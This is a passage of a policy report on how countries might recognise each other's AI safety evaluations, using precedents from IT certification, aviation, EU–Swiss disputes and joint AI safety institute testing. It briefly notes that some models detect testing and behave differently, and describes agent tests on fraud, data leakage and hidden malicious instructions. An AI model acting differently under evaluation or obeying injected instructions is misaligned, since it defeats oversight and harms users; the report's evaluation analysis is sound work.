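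Members accept each other's certificates only up to a limit. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's federal IT security office (BSI), gives the limit as EAL 2, or whatever level is specified in a jointly written set of requirements for that type of product. Other members have to recognise a German EAL 5 certificate only as EAL 2. The general limit was EAL 4 until members lowered it in 2014, after 14 years of experience. They wanted evaluations that different laboratories could reproduce, and the jointly written requirements were meant to provide them.

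The arrangement also has an exception for national security. Under the Common Criteria text in force before 2014, a country could refuse a certificate for a product that would protect classified information, but "in respect of that application only". A defence ministry could reject a firewall's certificate while a hospital in the same country still had to accept it. Because the exception applies to a particular use of a product rather than to a partner country, a government can invoke it without accusing anyone of poor testing.

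These limits may help to explain how the arrangement survived Snowden's disclosures. The NSA runs the American certification scheme, so after June 2013 every other member was accepting security certificates from the agency at the centre of the scandal. The members still signed the revised arrangement in September 2014. A government with important secrets to protect could test a product again. Nobody's personal data crossed a border because of a certificate, so a citizen like Schrems would have had little to complain about in court.

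### Accreditation without a treaty

Most ordinary testing laboratories, such as those that measure lead in paint or the strength of steel, get international recognition without a treaty. A national accreditation body checks each laboratory against an international standard. Accreditation bodies from other countries then inspect the national body, which APAC (2026), the Asia-Pacific group of accreditation bodies, calls peer evaluation. If the national body passes, it joins an arrangement whose members treat one another's accredited laboratories as equally reliable.

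Laboratories also take proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results, which can reveal a laboratory that gets measurements wrong despite perfect paperwork. AI evaluators could do something similar by separately testing the same model, and they have begun to hold joint exercises.

The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the worldwide arrangement for about 25 years. On 1 January 2026 a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over from ILAC and its sister body for certification. According to *Using the ILAC MRA Mark*, published by the British accreditation body UKAS, laboratories could keep using the old ILAC mark under their existing agreements. ILAC promised in a press release that the regional groups would continue peer evaluation. Laboratories lost no recognition because of the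 change. By contrast, when the Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, member companies lost their legal basis at once.

The arrangement is durable, but its main weakness is that it doesn't oblige regulators to accept an accredited laboratory's report. DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, says the arrangement leads to mutual recognition only if a government refers to it in law or the parties to a private scheme refer to it in a contract. Even DAkkS's own membership of the new organisation is for the German economics ministry to decide.

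Accreditation of AI evaluators would have the same strength and weakness. A court would have little to annul, and accreditation could continue through a diplomatic dispute, but country B's regulator could still disregard the report on model M. Accreditation would also need enough competent evaluators to inspect one another, and only a handful of governments have an evaluator that can test frontier models.

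### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have relied on each other's safety reviews for longer than almost any other regulators. The regulator in the country where a company designs an aircraft examines it in detail, and others usually approve it after a shorter review called validation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did the detailed examination for Boeing, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did it for Airbus. A 2011 agreement between the EU and the United States made the practice more formal. EASA's head, Patrick Ky, later told the European Parliament that the agreement had led to less and less European involvement in projects the FAA had approved (AIN, *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service*, 2021).

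The FAA, in turn, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. On the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner from the 1960s, those employees and the FAA underestimated the risk from MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in development, and the original safety assessment did not fully reflect the change. EASA's shorter review did not catch the problem either.

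Two 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people, according to Fortune (2020). China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. EASA followed on 12 March, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis to act. The FAA did not ground the aircraft until 13 March, and the 2011 agreement had not stopped Europe from acting first. Regulators that had spent years reducing their own checks stopped relying on the FAA's judgment within about two days.

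EASA then set four conditions for the aircraft's return, which AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX* lists:

- Investigators had to understand both accidents sufficiently.
- EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes and make them mandatory.
- EASA had to complete its own extended review of the design.
- Pilots had to receive adequate training.

EASA began its review with MCAS but soon widened it to cover the whole flight control system and how pilots interact with the aircraft, according to its report on the return to service. It asked Boeing and the FAA for information but drew its own conclusions. It also ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions, and Ky said the agency "did not rely on others to do this for us".

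The FAA published its final approval on 20 November 2020, according to an EASA statement. EASA gave its own 68 days later, on 27 January 2021, after also getting Boeing to promise further improvements. The extra delay was modest for airlines that had already waited 20 months. EASA could do its own review because it still employed engineers and test pilots able to examine an airliner. A country that had closed its own programme to save money would have had to either trust the FAA again or keep the aircraft grounded.

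The two agencies kept working together, but on different terms. Ky told Travel Weekly that EASA would increase its involvement in safety-critical systems on future American aircraft, including Boeing's 777X, and warned that the extra scrutiny would cause delays. He also wanted to revise the rules for changed products, under which a new version of an old design gets a lighter review. A later checkpoint of a model that an evaluator has already tested is the AI counterpart of a changed product.

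### "Managed" recognition

Nicolaidis and Shaffer argue that governments always manage the risk of accepting foreign rules and tests, and that they can do so in four ways. They can set conditions before recognition begins, limit how automatic it is, limit its scope, and keep some control afterwards. More of one can make up for less of another. For instance, partners that are unsure of each other might start with a narrow range of products and widen it as they learn more. The medicines agreement developed in much this way, 12 years after they wrote.

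They also distinguish trust between individual officials from confidence in institutions. Trust involves more risk because it goes beyond what the officials know. Confidence comes from regular exchanges, monitoring and knowledge of how the other side works. They call withdrawal the "nuclear option", available if everything else fails, and governments with milder options are less likely to need it.

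Shaffer (2002), in *Managing US-EU Trade Relations Through Mutual Recognition and Safe Harbor Agreements*, compared the 1998 agreement with Safe Harbor, which followed two years later. The two arrangements dealt with regulators' doubts very differently. Under the 1998 agreement, a sceptical agency could refuse to find its foreign counterpart competent. During the Safe Harbor talks, according to Nicolaidis and Shaffer, Europe's data protection authorities met BBB OnLine, a private American body that certified companies' privacy practices. They grew more comfortable with private oversight backed by the Federal Trade Commission, and the EU agreed to the scheme. The European Commission's decision then bound the authorities.

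Those meetings concerned whether companies would keep their promises, not the state surveillance that later brought Safe Harbor down. Nicolaidis and Shaffer note that even on the commercial side, the legal scholar Joel Reidenberg had questioned in 2001 whether the Federal Trade Commission had the powers the scheme assumed.

| Arrangement | Conditions set beforehand | How automatic | Scope | Control afterwards |
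|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | A company's signed letter describing its privacy policy | Transfers allowed from that day | Most personal data sent to member companies | American enforcement; European regulators could suspend transfers only in narrow cases |
| Chemical safety data | Common test methods and national laboratory inspections | Data accepted, decision left to each country | Non-clinical safety studies | Evaluation of each inspection programme every ten years |
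| Medicine inspections (2017) | Separate assessment of every authority | Foreign inspection normally replaces a second one | Routine inspections, without vaccines or plasma products | Reassessment, and a right to inspect at any time |
| Common Criteria | Licensed laboratories and approved national bodies | Certificate accepted up to a fixed level | IT security products | Refusal for classified uses |

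Safe Harbor was the quickest to begin working, and it had the weakest conditions at the start and left European regulators little control later. The FDA's caution delayed the medicines agreement for almost two decades, but the eventual recognition rested on findings that the FDA had made itself and could defend. This suggests that talks on an AI agreement should from the beginning include the evaluators and regulators who will have to rely on the results, even if the talks take longer.

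### Where AI differs

Chemicals and medicines change slowly. A rat study from ten years ago still describes the same chemical, and an OECD evaluation of laboratory inspectors once a decade may be enough. By contrast, no government had an institute dedicated to testing frontier models until late 2023. If a developer keeps releasing models about 93 days apart, as Anthropic did in 2025, it would release six or seven in the 617 days that the FDA took to recognise the EU's authorities. Recognising an evaluator once, instead of each report, would avoid some of that delay. But B would have to recheck the evaluator far more often than every ten years, because the evaluator's methods go out of date along with the models.

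The older regimes also have agreed test methods. Networks of national experts regularly update the OECD's guidelines, but at any given time there is a standard way to run a study. A frontier model's score can change with the computing budget, the software tools the model receives and the skill of the people prompting it. Evaluators in different countries do not yet have a common rulebook for resolving disagreements. Unlike chemicals, some models can also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

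About 1,000 new chemicals reach the market each year, so the cost of common guidelines and inspections is spread over many tests. Perhaps a few dozen frontier models appear in a year. The case for an AI agreement would therefore have to rest less on how many tests it saves than on how expensive and dangerous each test is, and on the evidence it gives countries that have no evaluator.

Mistakes would often be harder to reverse, too. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX because an airliner cannot legally fly without their permission. Nicolaidis and Shaffer noted in 2005 that some technologies escape this kind of control, citing a British government trying to stop people from watching foreign satellite television. A model with downloadable weights is even harder to control, because nobody can recall the copies. B's right to withdraw recognition of such a model is therefore of little use after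 release, which makes its right to question A's report beforehand much more important.

### Why these examples may be misleading

These five regimes are well documented largely because they lasted long enough to have staff who wrote about them. Much of the evidence of their success comes from the organisations that run them, such as the OECD's estimate of the savings from its own regime. Nicolaidis and Shaffer counted 95 mutual recognition agreements that governments had notified to the World Trade Organization by February 2005, about half of them for professional services such as accounting. Many of these agreements probably had little effect after they were signed, and few people study agreements that were never put into practice.

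The 1998 agreement gives a fairer picture of how often mutual recognition fails than the record of Mutual Acceptance of Data does, because its negotiators committed themselves to six annexes in advance. Three of them, on electrical safety, medicines and medical devices, stalled. That failure rate of one in two is not a forecast for AI, since the same governments negotiated all six annexes at the same time.

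It is also hard to tell whether caps, exceptions and rights to re-inspect helped these regimes survive. Cautious governments may choose both such terms and reliable partners, in which case the partners' reliability would explain part of the regimes' survival. A proper test would compare these regimes with ones that had similar safeguards and still collapsed, including those that governments suspended for political reasons while the laboratories were working well.

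## When governments withdraw recognition

Governments sometimes stop recognising foreign exchanges or laboratories that nobody has accused of poor work. The EU did this to Switzerland in 2019 and again in 2021, both times because talks on a wider treaty had stalled. It treated British clearing houses more leniently after Brexit, mainly because its own banks depended on them. Statistical studies suggest that countries seldom leave treaties, but they do not count cases where recognition ends without a country leaving a treaty.

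### Swiss stock exchanges

An EU law that took effect in 2018 restricted where EU investment firms could trade shares that were regularly traded in the EU. They could use a foreign exchange only if the European Commission had found that country's exchange rules equivalent to the EU's. In December 2017, the Commission recognised Swiss exchanges for one year and exchanges in the United States, Hong Kong and Australia with no end date. It extended the Swiss decision by six months and then let it expire on 30 June 2019.

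Agence Europe's *Equivalence for Swiss stock exchange expired on Sunday 30 June* (2019) attributed the expiry to a lack of progress on a framework agreement. The agreement would have required Switzerland to keep adopting EU rules in five areas, including free movement of people and product standards, but stock exchanges were not among them. Because the equivalence decision had an expiry date, the Commission could let it lapse without finding fault with Swiss supervision or defending a revocation in court.

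The lapse threatened SIX, the country's largest exchange. According to CapLaw (2025), a Swiss legal journal, foreign firms do most of the share trading there, and almost 60% of the foreign participants come from the EU or the wider European Economic Area (EEA).

Switzerland had prepared a response seven months earlier. The Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *FDF activates protective measure to protect stock exchange infrastructure* (2019) announced that Switzerland would ban EU trading venues from dealing in Swiss companies' shares, starting on 1 July. The law firm Loyens & Loeff explains that the EU's own rule no longer restricted trading in Swiss shares once they could not trade in the EU, so EU firms could carry on trading them in Zurich.

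This hurt both sides. EU venues lost their business in Swiss shares. Swiss companies could no longer list their shares in the EU as well as at home, although Mondaq's *Switzerland again allows dual listings in the EU* notes that they could still do so in the United States, Britain and Asia. Swiss bidders that wanted to pay in shares for a public takeover of an EU company also had to offer cash.

These costs did not bring the two sides to an agreement. Switzerland ended the framework talks in May 2021 and moved the ban into ordinary law in January 2024, according to *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025), a summary by the Swiss finance secretariat (SIF). It lifted the ban on 1 May 2025 because the EU had narrowed its rule to shares from the EEA, which made recognition unnecessary for this purpose. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to remove EU from stock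 exchange protection list* (2025) adds that Switzerland would continue to seek recognition.

Switzerland could protect its stock exchange because it controlled where Swiss companies' shares traded. A government whose AI evaluator lost recognition would rarely have similar power, because it cannot make a foreign regulator accept the evaluator's reports.

### Swiss medical devices

Switzerland and the EU also have an agreement to accept each other's product tests in 20 sectors, from lifts to medicines. Those sectors account for 76% of Swiss industrial exports to the EU, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). The agreement is based on the two sides having matching rules, so they have to update it when the rules change.

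New EU rules on medical devices took full effect on 26 May 2021, the same day Switzerland ended talks on a framework agreement with the EU. The European Commission's *Status of the EU-Switzerland Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA) for Medical Devices* (2021) explained that the MRA could not be fully updated without a deal on the framework agreement. The Commission called this "fundamentally a level playing field issue" and made no complaint about Swiss testing.

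In March the Commission had offered to keep existing certificates valid for up to three more years, but the two sides did not agree on the terms in time, so certificates that Swiss bodies had already issued immediately became invalid in the EU. For new medium- and high-risk devices, Swiss manufacturers had to use a testing body in the EU. They also needed a legal representative there. A pacemaker could lose its certificate even though neither the device nor the quality of the test had changed.

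Switzerland did not retaliate. A week earlier, it had changed its rules to keep accepting existing certificates from EU bodies. This presumably helped keep Swiss hospitals supplied, but it also gave EU manufacturers less reason to press for a settlement.

Most of the cost therefore fell on Swiss manufacturers. Their trade association, Swiss Medtech, estimated it at about 114 million francs at the start (roughly 2% of the industry's exports to the EU) and 75 million francs a year after that (roughly 1.4%). The association was lobbying for an update, so its estimate may be too high. The dispute about institutions also weakened the exchange of safety warnings. The Swiss government says that its regulators lost their place in the EU's system for monitoring devices on the market, which makes it harder for them to get information about unsafe products.

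In early 2026, Switzerland and the EU signed a new package of agreements, including an update of their product-testing agreement. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's European association, welcomed the update. Switzerland would have to keep its product rules in line with the EU's, and regular updates to the agreement would follow. Switzerland would also take part in EU market surveillance again and, unlike now, could go to arbitration if the EU refused another update.

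Almost five years passed between the lapse and the signing, and the package is still not in force. The Swiss upper house backed it in principle by 29 votes to 15 (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package*, 2026) and sent it to the lower house on 1 October (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate approves Erasmus+ funding and sends EU treaty to House*, 2026). The lower house was due to take it up in a session that ends on 18 December.

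A referendum could follow, and Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026) reports that two parliamentary committees disagree over what kind. One wants a mandatory vote, which would require a majority of both voters and cantons. The other wants a vote only if 50,000 citizens or eight cantons request it, and a simple majority of voters would decide. Under either procedure, voters could reject the package because of immigration, and the medical device manufacturers would lose their update with it.

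Recognition of AI safety evaluations would be especially easy to end by not updating the agreement. If two countries agreed to accept each other's results from a fixed list of tests, new models would soon make the list obsolete. Either government could then end recognition in practice by refusing to discuss a new list, even though the agreement stayed in force.

### British clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a financial contract and covers the loss if either defaults. London cleared most of the EU's business in some markets before Brexit and still does. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025) says that one British clearing house handles more than 90% of cleared euro interest-rate derivatives traded outside exchanges.

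Britain copied the relevant EU rules into its own law when it left, and the Bank of England kept supervising the clearing houses. The Commission accepted the British system as equivalent, but only until June 2022. It later issued new decisions extending recognition to June 2025 and then to June 2028. It can revoke the current decision at any time.

The Commission used the dates to push EU firms to rely less on London. In 2021 a working group with the EU's financial authorities found that building up clearing in the EU would take several years, so June 2022 was too soon. The latest extension gives the EU time to assess a new law that requires certain firms to hold accounts at EU clearing houses and clear some of their trades there. Finance industry associations had asked for recognition with no time limit, according to PostTrade 360's *EU's extension of UK CCP equivalence to 2028 was appreciated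 mostly* (2025).

The Commission announced both extensions almost five months before the old decision expired, so banks did not face a last-minute gap. FX News Group's *ESMA maintains recognition of LCH Limited as Tier 2 CCP* reports that the EU's markets regulator has since reviewed LCH, the dominant British clearing house, and kept its recognition in place until June 2028.

The Commission let the Swiss decision expire and renewed the British one. Suddenly losing access to London would have hurt EU banks and the EU's financial stability, whereas the EU could manage without recognising Zurich. But the EU is using the extra time to reduce its dependence on London. According to market data cited by ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, Frankfurt's Eurex took 5.1 percent of LCH's euro business in the year to the third quarter of 2025. As more business moves, the EU would lose less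 by letting recognition lapse in 2028.

### The threat to Canadian aircraft

On 29 January 2026 President Trump threatened to "decertify" Bombardier's Global Express business jet "and all aircraft made in Canada". He demanded that Canada approve four models from the American company Gulfstream and also threatened a 50% tariff, according to *Trump threatens 50% tariffs & to 'decertify' Canadian-made aircraft* (Johnson, 2026). The US register had 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft in service. *Trump says US decertifying Bombardier Global Express until Canada certifies Gulfstream* (2026) pointed out that it was unclear how the president could decertify any of them, because that is the FAA's job.

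Canada approved two of the Gulfstream models on 15 February and the other two on 23 February, 25 days after the threat. Gulfstream had applied for the first pair six years earlier and for the second in 2024, according to *Transport Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800* (Lynch, 2026). The EU had already approved all four.

AP (2026) reported that the FAA's own approval of the G700 and G800 required Gulfstream to prove by the end of the year that both aircraft worked properly when ice might form in the fuel system. Canada's regulator may have completed its review and been satisfied, or it may have given in to pressure. Outsiders cannot tell which, and that uncertainty could make other countries slower to rely on a Canadian approval.

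Trump renewed his threat after trade talks collapsed in August. On 7 September he wrote, "NO MORE SELLING BOMBARDIER IN THE UNITED STATES!", and accused Canada of blocking Gulfstream to protect its own manufacturer. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, disputed the accusation in The Canadian Press' *Fact check* (2026) and attributed the delay to Canada's rigorous certification process.

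Later that month the US government banned imports of many Canadian alcoholic drinks, motorcycles and dairy products, but took no action against Bombardier. Trump dropped the threat in October, saying he had learned that the company had a presence in Kansas. *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing US jobs* (Shepardson and Lampert, 2026) reports that Bombardier employs 1,500 people in Wichita and that Kansas lawmakers, including a Republican senator in a difficult re-election campaign, had called the White House.

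Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX because of evidence that it was unsafe. Gradek told AP that decertifying aircraft for trade reasons would be unprecedented. It still would be, because the United States never carried out its threat to do so.

### Who paid

| Case | Lever | Who bore the cost | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss stock exchanges | Expiry date, not renewed | EU trading venues and Swiss companies that wanted a second listing | EU rule narrowed in the meantime; no settlement on recognition |
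| Swiss medical devices | Failure to update | Mainly Swiss manufacturers | New agreement signed but not in force |
| British clearing houses | Expiry date, renewed twice | EU banks would have paid for a sudden end | Recognised until June 2028 |
| Canadian aircraft | Threat | Bombardier, and Canada's regulator if others now doubt its independence | No aircraft decertified |

No government in these cases revoked a recognition decision before it expired. The Commission has done so elsewhere, in July 2019, when it withdrew recognition of the rules on credit rating agencies in Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore because they no longer met the EU's stricter standards. But revocation is a formal act that needs reasons. A government that wants to put pressure on a partner without criticising the partner's institutions will find it easier to let a decision expire or leave an annex out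 of date.

Recognition was safest when ending it would have hurt influential people on the side making the decision. EU banks depended on London, and Bombardier had workers in a state with a politically vulnerable Republican senator. Swiss manufacturers had much less influence in Brussels. Their losses may have helped bring Switzerland back to negotiations, but the talks covered many other subjects, and Switzerland accepted an obligation to follow EU rules, which it had resisted for years.

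An AI evaluation agreement might have few defenders of this kind. If Washington stopped accepting British reports, AISI would lose influence, but no large British industry would lose sales. Among companies, American developers would have the most to lose, but only if they then had to pay for a second test.

### How often countries leave treaties

These four cases are a small and unrepresentative sample, chosen because they attracted attention. Researchers who study exits on a larger scale find them uncommon. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations since 1945. But he argued that exit was a more regular part of international law than scholars had assumed.

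A treaty can have dozens of members and usually continues when one leaves, so the figures do not mean that more than a quarter of treaties failed. If the average treaty had 20 members, only about 1.4% of memberships would have ended in withdrawal. Some withdrawals are also administrative, as when a country ratifies a revised labour convention and automatically leaves the old one. Helfer's count excludes bilateral treaties, and many recognition agreements are bilateral.

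In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied why countries leave intergovernmental organisations. Their data on 493 organisations since 1945 included about 200 withdrawals, or roughly three a year. They tested statistically whether withdrawals were associated with domestic politics, features of the organisation or relations between its members. Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences diverged from those of other members and when other countries had left. A country's power also mattered, but nationalist government was not the main factor.

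Their 2025 book, *Exit from International Organizations*, extends the data to 534 organisations and 198 countries, and adds cases of organisations suspending members. They argue that governments often use exit to negotiate changes in an organisation, and that leaving damages a country's reputation and its cooperation with others. The EU put similar pressure on Switzerland, but could do so without leaving an organisation.

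Both studies describe averages over many decades, which may be a poor guide to the present. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. Not all of them would meet the 2019 study's definition, but the total is about a third of the withdrawals that study recorded worldwide since 1945. The data also cannot prove that diverging preferences cause exits, because the same events may lead a government both to vote differently from its partners and to leave.

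### What recognition is worth to traders

Economists have measured only indirectly the benefit a country gives up when recognition ends. In *Trade Effects of Regional Standards Liberalization* (2007), Silja Baller studied trade in telecommunications equipment and medical devices. She used a two-stage gravity model to estimate first whether two countries traded a product at all and then how much they traded. Mutual recognition agreements on testing had a strong positive effect on both. The effect of adopting common standards was less clear.

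In *Regionalism in Standards* (2008), Maggie Xiaoyang Chen and Aaditya Mattoo compared how recognition agreements and common standards affected trade in different industries over time. Both increased trade between members. Non-member countries could lose from common standards, especially where the new standard was stricter than the old one. Recognition agreements were better for trade overall unless they contained restrictive rules of origin, which reserve the benefits for products made in member countries. With those rules, members traded more with each other and bought less from other countries.

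If B applied a rule of origin to AI, accepting A's reports only on models developed in A, a developer from a third country could pass the same tests with the same evaluator and still have to repeat them for B.

These results explain why exporters defend recognition, but they are weak evidence of what happens when it ends. Trade may not fall by as much as it once rose, because companies have already found customers and learned the foreign rules. Governments tend to sign such agreements with countries they already trade with heavily, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that. An agreement may also be in force without working in practice. A study that counted the 1998 EU–US agreement as working from the day it took effect would treat its stalled medical devices annex the same as its telecommunications annex.

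### Escape clauses

Recognition might last longer if governments could suspend part of it under pressure instead of withdrawing entirely. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner developed this argument for trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). A government signing an agreement does not know how much pressure it will later face at home. If that pressure becomes exceptional and the agreement is rigid, the government must either comply and suffer serious political damage or break the agreement. An escape clause lets it suspend its obligations temporarily, accepting a penalty, and resume them later.

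The penalty has to be high enough to discourage routine use but less harmful to the government than leaving the agreement. Suppose the political pressure on a government varies at random between 0 and 10 each year, with every level equally likely, and leaving would do it 8 units of harm on the same scale. The government chooses whichever option harms it least.

| Price of using the clause | Years in which the government suspends | Chance that it leaves in a given year |
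|---|---|---|
| No clause | None | 20% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% |
| 6 | 40% | 0% |
| 7.5 | 25% | 0% |
| 9 | None | 20% |

These numbers are invented, but the trade-off comes from Rosendorff and Milner's theory. Without an escape clause, the agreement lasts five years on average. If the penalty for using the clause is 7.5, the government never leaves, but it sometimes suspends recognition in years when it would otherwise have complied. If the penalty is 9, the clause is useless because the government loses less by leaving.

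The usual objection is that governments will abuse the clause, as the government in this example does when the price is 1. The agreement formally remains in force, but the government's partner gets the promised benefit in only one year out of ten and has little reason to stay. The example also assumes that leaving always costs 8, but an agreement that a government suspends most of the time is worth less, so leaving it costs less too.

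World trade rules offer some evidence that governments use a measure less often when they must compensate their partners or risk retaliation. A government that uses a "safeguard" to block a surge of imports is supposed to offer its trading partners compensation, and they may eventually retaliate if it does not. Anti-dumping duties, which target goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices, require no compensation. Since 1995 governments have opened thousands of anti-dumping investigations but only hundreds of safeguard investigations. The two measures have different legal tests, so compensation and retaliation are probably not the only reasons for the gap.

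*Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt, 2008) found that countries with a working anti-dumping system were more likely to join the world trade regime, made tighter promises on tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. This supports the theory's claim that governments promise more when they have a way out. But these countries also differ in other ways, such as how capable their civil services are, and the study could only partly correct for this.

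An expiry date is another form of flexibility. For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 treaties from the United Nations collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. She found that governments tend to include features such as limited duration and escape clauses when they are unsure how an agreement will turn out. Her earlier work explains that a time limit can help by letting the parties try the agreement, learn who gains from it and renegotiate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, first ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

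Koremenos's sample shows when governments choose these terms, but not whether the terms help agreements last. The Swiss exchange case shows a risk of expiry dates in particular. The Commission used the deadline as leverage in talks about something else, rather than using the 18 months of recognition to learn about Swiss exchanges, and nothing in the decision prevented this.

### What exit counts miss

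Both the cases and the statistics show that political disagreement can end cooperation that is working well, but they give very different impressions of how often this happens. None of the four disputes in this section would appear in Helfer's count. The EU–Swiss agreement on product testing is still in force, although its medical devices chapter has been largely useless for new devices since 2021. The decisions on exchanges and clearing houses were never treaties, and the aircraft threat ended without a withdrawal.

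Counting exits also misses agreements that officials never fully put into practice, such as the 1998 EU–US annex on medicine inspections, so low exit rates overstate how durable recognition is. For an AI agreement, the number of foreign evaluations a regulator used in the past year, and the number it chose to repeat, would be a better measure than a list of signatories.

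## Do evaluators in different countries reach the same results?

Evaluators in different countries can get nearly the same score on a simple test, but they may have to compare their code and settings first. In the International Network's pilot exercise of November 2024, three institutes tested the same model, and their scores on one test differed by more than nine points. Later exercises covered AI agents, which use software tools as well as answering questions. Agents were harder to grade, and those exercises included few direct comparisons between institutes.

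If somebody sued over country B's acceptance of country A's report on model M, the claimant's lawyers would ask whether anyone else had obtained the same result. B's regulator would have a weak answer if it could not repeat the test and nobody else had tried. Ministers would ask the same question after an accident, and a regulator that had relied on a number it could not reproduce would be easy to blame.

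### Three scores for one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used easy public tests because they wanted to learn how to work together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the institutes' initial scores for the model were 89.9% (Singapore), 94.8% (Britain) and 96.4% (the United States).

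All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason in writing. They shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the software that picked out its final answer. A model that runs out of space before it states an answer gets no credit, however good its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

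On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer, the United States scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave only basic instructions. None of the teams had made a mistake, but a regulator with a pass mark of 80 would have passed the model based on the American report and failed it based on either of the others.

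For a dangerous ability, the highest valid score matters most, because attackers can refine their instructions too. Averaging the three scores would understate what the model can do.

### Grading in ten languages

The first of two exercises in 2025 tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The American institute, which had helped lead the pilot, did not take part.

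The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about subjects such as violent crime, privacy and piracy. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and the institutes graded the answers in languages their staff knew. Because Singapore ran all the tests, the exercise is better evidence about how institutes grade answers than about whether different laboratories get the same results from the same test.

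A third AI model also graded every answer. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreements occurred when the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

Local law complicated the grading too. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's graders pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so the request was legal. Evaluators in two countries may therefore have good reasons to grade identical answers from a model differently.

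### Testing agents

The same nine participants carried out the next exercise, which they called the Network's largest so far. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two parts. Singapore led the first, which tested whether two AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent passed a task by, for example, refusing to create a false identity.

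One agent passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14% to 35%. Two AI graders disagreed with the humans on 15% to 41% of tasks. The humans also disagreed with one another about what counted as safe, for example whether an agent may send a doctor a patient's details without removing the patient's name. Canada's chapter gives the first agent's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while France's gives it as 60%, perhaps because the two institutes handled unclear cases differently.

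A good score could also be misleading. In Farsi, the agents often resisted malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page, but the Canadian institute concluded that the agents were probably less able to follow such instructions. It expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

AISI led the second part, on hacking. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two other open models, labelled E and F, on 40 professional-level hacking puzzles and 79 easier ones. They started with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings, so they mostly divided the work instead of checking one another's scores.

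The choice of puzzles affected success most. Doubling the token cap hardly helped, although the participants warned that it might matter more for stronger models. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the two models. On the easier puzzles, Model E's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F was less sensitive, probably because it had other limits on randomness. The report's closing summary swaps the two models, which could mislead a regulator who reads only the summary.

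Faulty tests lowered some scores. The instructions for one puzzle gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A regulator that saw only the final scores would have attributed some of these failures to a lack of ability.

Singapore and South Korea have since jointly tested whether agents leak data during routine office work. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) warn that human and automated grading may still differ when people disagree about a task and its context.

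### After the UK–US tests of 2024

The British and American institutes also tested some commercial models together before release in 2024. For OpenAI's o1, released that December, they ran what they called "separate but complementary tests". This let them test more during a short period of access, but it provided little evidence of whether they would get the same score on the same test.

No regular programme of joint pre-release testing appears to have replaced that work. Each institute now has its own agreements with developers, and they cooperate on particular projects, such as the Kimi K3 assessment of July 2026 and a paper on how to analyse test logs. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) still named the American centre as a partner.

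Evaluators may be finding it harder to repeat each other's tests before a model is released. Some testers told Axios that they now have far less time with models before release, while the computing cost of tests is rising (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

### What the Network asks evaluators to record

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses many of the problems that the joint exercises exposed. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading.

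| Subject | What the guide asks for | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Define the ability to be measured before testing | Two tests with similar names measure different skills |
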